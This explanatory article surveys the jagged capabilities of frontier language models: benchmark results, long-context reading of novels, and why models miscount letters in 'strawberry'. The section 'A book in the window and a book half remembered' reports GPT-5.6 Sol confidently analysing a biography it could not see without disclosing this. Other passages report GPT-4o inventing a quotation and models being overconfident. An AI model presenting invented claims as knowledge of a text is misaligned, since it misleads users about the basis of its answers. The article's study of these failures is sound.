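# Uneven capabilities of frontier language models and their errors about their own abilities

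## What it means for a model's capabilities to be uneven

Frontier models are the most capable large language models, which are programs that write text using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. They include the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier model can do work that very few people could do and still get wrong a question that almost anybody would get right. Researchers call such abilities uneven, or more often "jagged". They differ so sharply from human abilities that a model's success at a hard task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed at one that looks easier.

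Examples of both extremes appeared within four days in late November 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude's help. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, stated in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. Several independent checkers had accepted it, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. It still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22 because its rules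 require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

On November 24, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented 544 elementary questions on which frontier models still make mistakes. One question includes a picture of a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Models from more than one company fail to give the correct answer, which is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

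The contrast is real but easy to overstate. The proof was joint work. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge steered the research toward a promising approach, and his announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, so nobody has shown that the same model did both things. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but also reports that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. A failed attempt does little harm in such a project, because Lean rejects faulty steps and only one attempt has to succeed. A person who asks about a neon sign gets one answer and has no such checker. The Google researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in a panel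 of five had failed at least once. The contrast remains even so, because nobody would expect a strong number theorist with normal eyesight to have trouble naming the color of a letter.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks eighteen Vietnamese school exams by students' average mark and again by the mark each of several models earned. If models found the same things hard as people do, the two rankings would agree. For Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, the rank correlation was 0.04, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For five closed commercial models, it was between -0.14 and 0.22. Qwen3.5-27B scored a perfect 10 on the 2025 mathematics exam, which was the hardest for students, who averaged 4.78 out of 10. With only eighteen exams, a correlation would have to reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed weak agreement but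 probably not strong agreement.

The unevenness also appears in ordinary work, not only in puzzles. The blogger thezvi judged in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but he found that most user feedback on the model was also negative.

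### How a model produces an answer

How a model processes a question and produces an answer helps explain several of the odd failures. Before the model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers rather than the letters themselves, which matters for the well-known question of how many r's are in "strawberry". The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one request. It must hold the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the part of the answer already written.

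The model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens in its context, written P(next token | all tokens so far). A program then selects one token and adds it to the context, and the computation starts again. The program usually selects the token at random, weighted by these probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens.

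The same question can get different answers because the model samples each token from a probability distribution. Suppose somebody asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash just down the road, and the model gives "drive" a 90 percent probability as its first word and "walk" 10 percent. (The numbers are invented.) Over many repetitions, about one answer in ten will begin with "walk". Since every token becomes part of the input for the next, an unlucky first word can affect the rest of the answer, and the model may go on to write a fluent justification for walking.

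A model's probabilities come from its training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known solution or code that has to pass a test. The signal from such a check is called a verifiable reward. Verifiable rewards are plentiful in mathematics and programming but not in many everyday tasks. For example, nobody can write a simple program that checks whether an answer fits what the user wanted.

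Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps become part of the context, so the final answer can build on them, much as a person works through long multiplication on paper. This takes more time and tokens, and products often let the user or the software decide how much reasoning the model does. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reasoning setting the testers used.

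A model can produce only the kinds of output it was built for, which for most of the systems discussed here means text. To do anything else, it needs a tool, which is a program outside the model, such as a search engine, a code runner or a timer. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context as more tokens. Without a timer, the model can still write "that took four minutes" because this is a likely continuation, even though nothing has measured the time.

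A model therefore has to be distinguished from a product built around it, such as ChatGPT. The company behind the product adds its own instructions, a choice of tools, filters, perhaps a memory of past conversations, and sometimes a rule for deciding which of several models will handle a request. Any of these may cause a bad answer in a chat window. Researchers mostly test models through an API, which lets their programs send requests to a model without using the chat window, so their scores may not carry over to what the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a study with nine benchmarks, found that they do not do so reliably. Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions with single answers so that the results would reflect the model and not the tools or software around it.

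### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Long before language models, researchers noticed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement. His explanation, now part of what people call Moravec's paradox, was that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may be much simpler.

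The neon sign fits Moravec's paradox well enough, but letter counting and the car wash do not, since both questions arrive as plain text and require neither sight nor movement. Language models do well at some writing and reasoning tasks and badly at others, though Moravec expected machines to be good at this kind of work. Describing this unevenness required a new word.

The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, September 2023), a working paper on office work. The paper describes a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that they do worse with it, where tasks on opposite sides can look equally difficult to the person doing them. That definition concerns people who use a model, but in July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the word to models themselves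 when he wrote on X of "jagged intelligence". The best models of the time could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, whereas in people, he noted, such abilities tend to grow together from childhood. Most writers now use "jagged" in Karpathy's sense, often while citing the 2023 study, and later work has tried to measure jaggedness with a single number, a jaggedness index.

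### The experiment with consultants

People cite the study behind the word "jagged" for more than it tested. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in the version published in *Organization Science*, report on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at that level. All of them first did a practice task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 plus a short course of videos and documents on writing prompts.

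Roughly half of the consultants, 385 people, got work that the researchers had tested beforehand and judged to be inside the frontier. They had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 subtasks, from listing ideas to writing a press release. Three human graders scored each response. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would choose the wrong brand.

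| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: share of subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: share with the right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent higher. Those who had done poorly on the practice task gained the most. On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of right answers by 19 percentage points across both GPT-4 groups. Consultants who also took the prompt course did worse than those who had only the model, though the difference is statistically weak.

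The last line of the table may be the most useful today. The graders of the brand case did not know the right answer and scored only how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. They preferred the recommendations made with GPT-4, even among the wrong ones. Using GPT-4 therefore made errors both more common and harder to spot.

The experiment is limited as evidence about unevenness because it included only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers had designed that task to fall outside it. The result shows what happens when skilled people rely on a model that is wrong, but not how often such tasks come up in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model may not make the same mistake with the spreadsheet.

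### Missing, unreliable and misjudged abilities

People use "jagged" for failures that have little in common. A model may lack an ability, have it but use it only some of the time, or incorrectly report whether it has the ability. The last error concerns what the model writes about a task, so it can occur whether or not the model can do the task.

The clearest recent case of a missing ability is visual. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 85 items from 17 tasks, including counting the separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved 9 items, or 10.6 percent. Claude Fable 5, which ranks high in programming and reasoning, solved 3.5 percent. Three human participants averaged 96.1 percent. All the models ran at their highest effort settings, so too little reasoning probably doesn't explain their low scores. Each task had only five items, so a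 zero on one task would be weak evidence, but GPT-5.5 scored zero on eleven tasks, and bad luck is unlikely to explain 55 misses. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

A model can have an ability but use it unreliably. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt and 100 percent when the scoring allowed repeated attempts, so they were capable of answering every question. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

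A good early example of the third failure comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,700 very difficult academic questions that Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. Models of that time got few of them right, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* reports that they were also systematically overconfident, attaching high confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. Not knowing an obscure fact about hummingbird anatomy is a minor fault, but claiming near certainty about it is a separate one that learning more anatomy would not necessarily fix. Models can also make the opposite error and decline tasks they could have done.

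The difference between a missing ability and an unreliable one is a matter of degree. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 visual items, and different models mostly solved different items, which could reflect some real skill or lucky guesses. A tester can help distinguish these by asking many times, in different wordings and with more reasoning allowed. To find out whether a model misjudges its own abilities, the tester also has to ask it to predict how it will do and compare the prediction with the result.

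The distinction between unreliable and missing abilities matters in practice because a remedy for one can be useless for the other. If a model is right nine times in ten, running it several times and taking the most common answer will remove most of the errors. If the model lacks the ability, this procedure yields the same wrong answer each time. A tool may help in that case, such as a code runner for counting letters, but in many products the model has to decide when to call the tool, and a model that overestimates its ability to count may never do so.

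## Reading several novels at once

A context window of one million tokens can hold about seven novels of 100,000 words each. English prose comes to roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so each novel takes up about 130,000 tokens and seven take up 910,000. The other 90,000 tokens are for the question, any reasoning steps and the answer, although a model may misjudge how much room it has left. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of one million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so either model could take in the whole novel in one request.

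An adult reading at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute would need about 49 hours to read the seven novels, which total 700,000 words. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, sent several models long texts from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, and measured how long each took to produce the first token of its reply. Given about 850,000 tokens, or six and a half novels, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol took roughly 15 and 17 seconds. A person would need 45 hours to read the same amount, roughly 10,000 times as long.

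Epoch AI turned reasoning off and told the models to reply with just "OK", so the times measure only how fast a model can take in text. Answering a difficult question about the novels would take longer, and a reply of "OK" is no evidence that the model could answer one.

### Why a model takes in text faster than it writes

A language model is a stack of layers, often dozens. Every token enters the stack as a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer updates that vector using information from earlier tokens.

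When a user submits a novel, all its tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them at the same time, one layer after another. The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token answer therefore ordinarily takes 1,000 consecutive passes through all the layers.

Epoch AI's measurements imply that Claude Sonnet 5 reads a 130,000-token novel in about two seconds. At an assumed writing speed of 100 tokens a second, it would need about 22 minutes to write a novel of the same length.

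Long inputs still require a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Epoch AI found signs of this in OpenAI's models. An extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to GPT-5.6 Sol's time when the context already held 100,000 tokens, and 0.32 seconds when it held a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they added about 0.13 seconds at either length, which suggests that Anthropic uses a design with fewer comparisons. Long inputs also make output more expensive. Belcak and colleagues found that in three openly available models, an output token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

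### How a model finds a passage

The comparisons between tokens are called attention, and they are how a model gets from a question to the relevant place in a book. For every token, a layer computes three vectors. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that token's position, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value holds the information itself. The layer multiplies the query of the current token with the key of each earlier token to get a score, which is high when the two match. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

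weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Finally, it multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum on. A model does this many times in every layer, with different queries and keys.

Suppose somebody asks what color coat the heroine wore at the station. The question's words produce queries that match the keys of "coat" and "station" in chapter 12. Those words and their neighbors get most of the attention weight, and their values carry "green" forward to the position where the model predicts its answer. This makes a single sentence with distinctive words easy to find, even hundreds of pages back.

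More tokens do compete for attention in a longer text. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token. Among 1,000 tokens, it gets e^10 / (e^10 + 999), or 96 percent of the weight. Among a million, it gets only 2 percent, and its lead would have to grow to about 17 points to bring it back to 96. Real models have many sets of queries and keys, and their developers train them on long texts, so these numbers don't predict how often a model fails. They only show how the same sentence can become harder to find in a longer text.

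Combining evidence is harder still. Suppose a guest in a detective novel mentions in chapter 2 that she has never visited the house before, then in chapter 30 goes straight to the hidden cellar door. Neither sentence mentions the murder, so a question about the murderer matches neither well. The remark in chapter 2 also becomes suspicious only because of chapter 30, but a model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its vectors for chapter 2 can't reflect what happens in chapter 30. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) makes a similar point about detective fiction, noting that what a model can use depends on the position of the evidence as well as its relevance.

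A person who reaches chapter 30 can turn back to earlier chapters. A model in reasoning mode can do something similar by writing down the clue about the cellar door, which then becomes part of the context and produces new queries. But it can miss something at each step. If a model finds each necessary passage 90 percent of the time and an answer depends on five of them, it will find all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9^5), assuming the misses are independent.

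### True and false claims about new novels

For a while, the usual test of a long context window was the "needle in a haystack". The tester inserts one unrelated sentence into a long text and asks for the fact it contains. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100 percent on this test at 128,000 tokens. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with such scores could also follow a novel.

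The NoCha benchmark contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. The claims were written mostly by people who had read the books. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to know them from training. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same matter. One example on the NoCha website is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. According to the true claim, the character Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a key opens, despite her skills. According to the false claim, her skills allow her to work it out.

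The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25 percent and a model that calls every claim true scores zero. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 percent. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2 percent despite its success on needle-in-a-haystack tests. None of the openly available models did better than guessing.

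People found the task easy. Readers who checked 152 of the claims agreed with the official answer on 148, or 97.4 percent, while GPT-4o was right on about 77 percent of single claims. The readers' figure is often compared with GPT-4o's 55.8 percent, but it shouldn't be, because that score is for pairs of claims.

For 121 of the pairs, annotators also judged how much of the book a reader would need to check each one. Nearly half required the whole book. The commercial models averaged 59.8 percent on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, 47.6 percent on those that depended on a longer passage, and 41.6 percent on those that depended on the whole book. One would expect this order from how attention works, but the size of the gap is uncertain because only about 15 of the pairs needed just a sentence or two.

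Tests on four collections of short stories give better evidence that length itself lowers scores. Karpinska and colleagues gave models the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the entire collection (about 129,000 tokens on average). For one collection, the additional stories lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 44.5 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored lower with the additional stories, while Google's Gemini models were less affected. Since the claims were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

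A model could label a claim correctly without having followed the story. Three of the researchers checked the explanations for books they had read themselves. When GPT-4o gave the right label, its explanation contained an error in 15 of 69 cases, or 21.7 percent. The rate was 16.9 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 65.9 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one case GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped to dispose of a body, but supported this with an invented quotation in which one character seizes another by the neck.

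### Where long novels cause trouble

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) examined the length at which models begin to fail, which a pair score does not show. It tested seven models from early 2025 on forty English novels from Project Gutenberg, ten in each of four length groups. The models had to summarize the plot with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

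Nobody had written reference answers for the forty novels, so the researchers measured each model's consistency with itself. They had the model do the task chapter by chapter, combined the results, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely its answer for the whole novel resembled the combined one. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the seven models.

| Length of the novel in tokens | GPT-4.1: plot summary | GPT-4.1: characters' locations | GPT-4.1: time passed |
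|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Over 128,000 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Randomly paired answers | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, but this is too strong for summaries. GPT-4.1's summary scores did not fall at all, and those of Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model from Meta, hardly changed. Other models' scores fell sharply, with DeepSeek V3 going from 0.75 on the shortest novels to 0.30 on the longest. The conclusion is better supported for the characters' locations, where a model has to notice every move and keep only the latest one. All the models did badly at this, even with short novels.

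The researchers also changed the input to see what the models relied on. When the models got only the title and author, their summary scores fell by about a third and their location scores fell to almost zero, so the models must have used the text for both. Their estimates of elapsed time were no worse without the novel, which makes those estimates poor evidence of reading. When the question concerned only the first part of a novel, removing the rest improved the answers, most of all for the longest books. This agrees with the result for the short-story collections.

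The researchers acknowledge that the method measures whether a model is consistent, so a model that makes the same mistake in both conditions gets a high score. A model could even lose points for understanding a scene better after seeing the whole novel.

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,305 questions about 89 novels, which average over 200,000 tokens. Annotators, mostly students of English literature, wrote the questions and answers about novels they knew well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models, with 62.3 percent when it wrote its own answers and 77.9 percent when it chose from four options. Human readers scored 90 and 97 percent respectively on a sample of 100 questions.

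GPT-4 correctly answered 64 percent of the questions that needed a single piece of evidence, but 33 percent of those that needed several. On questions about how many times something happens in a book, where missing one occurrence makes the answer wrong, it scored only 21 percent. When the researchers also asked for supporting passages, GPT-4's evidence scored an average of 32 out of 100, though some of the low marks may reflect answers in the wrong format.

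People often cite NovelQA for a drop in accuracy when the evidence lies more than 100,000 tokens into the novel. GPT-4 fell from 53.6 to 32.0 percent and Claude 2.1 from 62.0 to 30.6 percent. GPT-4's window held only 128,000 tokens and Claude 2.1's held 200,000, and the researchers cut longer novels from the end to make them fit. Some of the questions about late evidence therefore concerned pages that the models had never received. The drop reflects what a user would have experienced, but it probably exaggerates how badly the models used the text they received.

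### What the models of 2026 can do

Most of these scores are from models at least two years old, and one of the weaknesses has since almost disappeared. Companies now most often report MRCR, a harder variant of the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester fills the context with a long artificial conversation in which the user repeatedly makes the same request, such as for a poem on a certain subject. The model then has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem. The eight-needle version contains eight such replies, so the model has to find the right one among several on the same topic.

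The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) compared three models that all accepted a million tokens and found very different scores on this test. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a nearly perfect score.

| Model | MRCR v2, eight needles, at or near one million tokens | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
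| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the figures for the OpenAI models cover inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, while those for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are for a full million. OpenAI also ran its own test on its own model and reported the best result at any reasoning setting. Even so, a rise from 36.6 to 96.3 percent between two of its models in half a year is too large to dismiss. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, said OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

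If so, the problem is finding the right passage. An MRCR question describes exactly what the model has to look for, while a question about a character's motives may share no words with the scenes that answer it. The long-context part of OpenAI's launch table contains no test on novels. Fiction.liveBench is closer to ordinary reading. According to Epoch AI, its 36 questions about 30 stories require a model to work out what characters know, the order of events and what the text only implies.

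Models from the first half of 2026 still had trouble combining evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and required each answer to cite the numbers of the lines that support it. In one example, Stuart has been vegan for years, according to one line of the text, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. A model gets full credit only if it names Stuart and cites that line.

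For one set of questions, Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts in a long list of unrelated ones, and a model needed both to answer. When the list was about 2,000 tokens long, every frontier model they tested answered correctly and cited the right lines at least 98 percent of the time, so the questions were easy. But across texts of up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens, models often cited incomplete evidence when two lines were relevant. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because in some of the tests the second line stated something the model would already know, such as what a dish contains, and it could answer correctly without that line. They would still be a problem for a lawyer or an editor who wants every relevant passage.

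The evidence is thinner for whole novels. The benchmark *SagaScale* (January 2026) found that most of twelve frontier models still struggled with English novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens, twice the length of those in NoCha. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. *Attention Flows* (April 2026) compared summaries of novels by models and by people, and found systematic differences in style and in which parts of the book they drew on. These differences don't necessarily make the models' summaries worse, but they suggest that models weigh the parts of a story differently from human readers, which a needle test can't detect.

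An older claim is that models become less reliable as the input grows, even on trivial tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot*, which gave the effect its name, reported this for 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Chroma sells a database for retrieving short passages, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the short-story experiment in NoCha points the same way. The position of the relevant passage can matter too. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance could drop by more than 20 percent when the answer moved to another position. Astra's scores make it unlikely that length or position severely affects its ability to find passages, but they don't show whether length still affects its judgment of a plot.

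### Whether the whole book has to be in the window

A user can often avoid the problem by giving the model less text. Belcak and colleagues kept the context short, typically 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, by storing long documents outside it and letting the model open parts of them with a tool. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad range of tasks, including questions about long documents, and reported little or no loss of accuracy. They concluded that models may not need long context windows.

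For novels, the answer depends on how the software chooses the parts. The simplest method splits a book into passages and gives the model those that most resemble the question. Karpinska and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which scored 49.7 percent when given 50 excerpts, on average 17 percent of a book, and 55.8 percent when given the whole book. With the excerpts, it scored 73.3 percent on the small set of pairs that one or two sentences could settle, but only 41.4 percent on those that needed the whole book. Banerjee and colleagues found the reason in a collection of news articles, where this kind of search found one relevant passage far more reliably than all of them. A search for "murderer", for example, would probably miss the passage about the hidden cellar door.

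*SagaScale* likewise found that supplying the full novel can beat other methods by a large margin, but also that much of the difficulty disappears when the model directs the search itself. After reading about the cellar door, the model can go back and look for it. Belcak and colleagues used a method of this kind, which may explain why short contexts worked so well for them. There is therefore little reason to load seven novels to answer a question about a single scene. There is more reason to load a whole novel when the question is about how a character changes over the course of it, but the other six can still be left out.

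### A book in the window and a book half remembered

A model can also answer questions about a book that is not in its context window, using what its weights retain from training. It can retain a great deal of a famous book, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long passages that models reproduced almost word for word. For most books, it retains a mix of facts from reviews, summaries and quotations. Attention lets a model go back to the exact words of a text in its context window, but the model has no comparable way to look something up in its training data.

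Recalling a novel from training and reading it in the prompt are easy to confuse because both produce fluent answers. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 their questions without giving it the novels, it got 34.3 percent right when it wrote its own answers, compared with 46.9 percent when it had the text. With four options to choose from, it scored 60.9 percent without the text, where guessing would give 25 percent. Many of the novels were classics, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model used the text it was given. NoCha avoids most of this problem by using recent novels.

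Knowledge from training can also interfere with how a model uses a text in its context window. Banerjee and colleagues inserted lines that contradicted common knowledge and found that the models became much worse at citing the lines that supported their answers. Citations therefore need extra checking when a question is about an altered edition or a novel in which familiar facts do not hold.

One person tested how a model responds when it has neither the text of a book nor much memory of it. He bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School in England. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and he could find no digital version. He told GPT-5.6 Sol that he was reading the book and asked what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

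The model replied that Winterbottom's assessment "feels slightly generous". It had searched the internet and found a useful school register that listed Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870. It then explained why Winterbottom had exaggerated, and suggested that he was using cricket to present Fry as energetic and physically confident. The tester, who had read the book, said these comments bore no relation to its contents. The model did not mention that it had no access to the text at any of the reasoning settings he tried. When he added a request for humility and no unsubstantiated claims, it admitted this at only one setting, while at the others its conclusions just became "cautious" and "tentative".

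One person tested one book with essentially one question, which assumed that the model could see the description. He withheld the correct answer so that he could use it on future models, so nobody else can check how wrong the replies were without finding a copy of the book. Others can more easily verify that the model did not admit it couldn't see the description, since that does not depend on what Winterbottom wrote. More reasoning did not help, and it could not have supplied the missing pages.

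A user can guard against this by putting the text into the context window, asking the model to quote the passage that supports its answer, and searching the book for the quoted words. The search takes a few seconds and is needed because GPT-4o invented a quotation from a novel it had been given in full.

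## Counting the r's in "strawberry"

The best-known failure of language models is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". In the summer of 2024, people began asking chatbots how many there are, and ChatGPT and several others often answered two instead of three. Screenshots spread on social media, and in August the linguistics blog Language Log collected some of them in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024).

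Chatbots' later replies were often stranger than their first answer. Inc magazine published a conversation in which the user spelled the word in pieces and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word to make it seem like there are three" and that there were still only two. The writer John Scalzi complained that a chatbot could agree that there were three and then give the wrong number again later in the same conversation. One reader of the blog got GPT-3.5 to accept any number up to seven by adding one r at a time. Another found that a chatbot correctly counted the r's in "raspberry", which has the same number of r's and the same ending.

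These stories rarely mention the model's settings, and people who got the right answer had little reason to post it. But the error also occurred with other words. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it was wrong on 15.25 percent of them. Many English words have one r or none, so the error rate was probably higher for words with several, like "strawberry".

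### What the model receives instead of letters

The usual explanation is tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry".

The model receives only each token's number in a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. It uses this number to look up a vector, called the token's embedding, which it learned in training. The number is arbitrary and doesn't encode that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's. For "strawberry", the first layer therefore receives three vectors rather than ten letters. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, gives this as the reason models "until recently" got the question wrong.

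A model has to recall how a token is spelled, like a person who has heard a word but not seen it. It can learn spellings from clues in its training text, such as dictionaries, typing errors and words spelled out with hyphens. The model predicts the next token in such text better if its vector for "berry" contains some information about the letters, so training gradually puts that information there. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) looked for this letter information in 16 openly available models in *Character Information in Language Models*. About 70 percent of what they could read from a word's tokens was already in the embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

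This is an inefficient way to learn spelling, because the same word can reach the model in many forms. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation marks, for which GPT-4 uses 22 different tokens. The vocabulary has eleven tokens for "apple", and the model has to learn the spelling of each.

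To answer "3" immediately, GPT-4o has to recall that the word's three tokens contain zero, one and two r's, add these numbers, and make "3" the most likely next token, all in one pass through its layers. Tokenization makes the recall necessary, but it does not explain why a model that recalls the letters correctly fails to add up the r's.

### Testing the tokenization explanation

Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 random words and asked how many times each letter occurs in each word. A word counted as wrong if the model miscounted any of its letters. GPT-4o did best but still failed on 17 percent of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

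The models miscounted letters in common words about as often as in rare ones. Errors correlated somewhat with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and much more strongly with repeated letters. Repetition was measured as the total number of letters minus the number of different letters, which is two for "strawberry", and its correlation with errors was between 0.45 and 0.72. The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, and they were usually right about letters that occurred once. When a letter occurred two or three times, their wrong answers were mostly too low.

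Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice within one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens, and found similar error rates. Since the models could usually detect a single occurrence, the researchers concluded that the main problem is counting, not tokenization.

The comparison does show that it matters little whether the tokenizer separates the two letters. But the model has to recall the letters in both conditions, because it doesn't receive them in either. A model that had learned which letters "berry" contains, but not how many of each, would also count the b correctly and the r's incorrectly. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility. They also suggest that models may favor zero and one because those are the right answers for most letters in most words.

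Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether tokenization explains why models miscount letters. They asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4 percent of the time and the others between 27.2 and 60.8 percent. The researchers then put spaces, commas or dashes between the letters, and in another test forced the tokenizer to make each letter a separate token. The models did about as well as before or worse, so Xu and Ma rejected the tokenization explanation.

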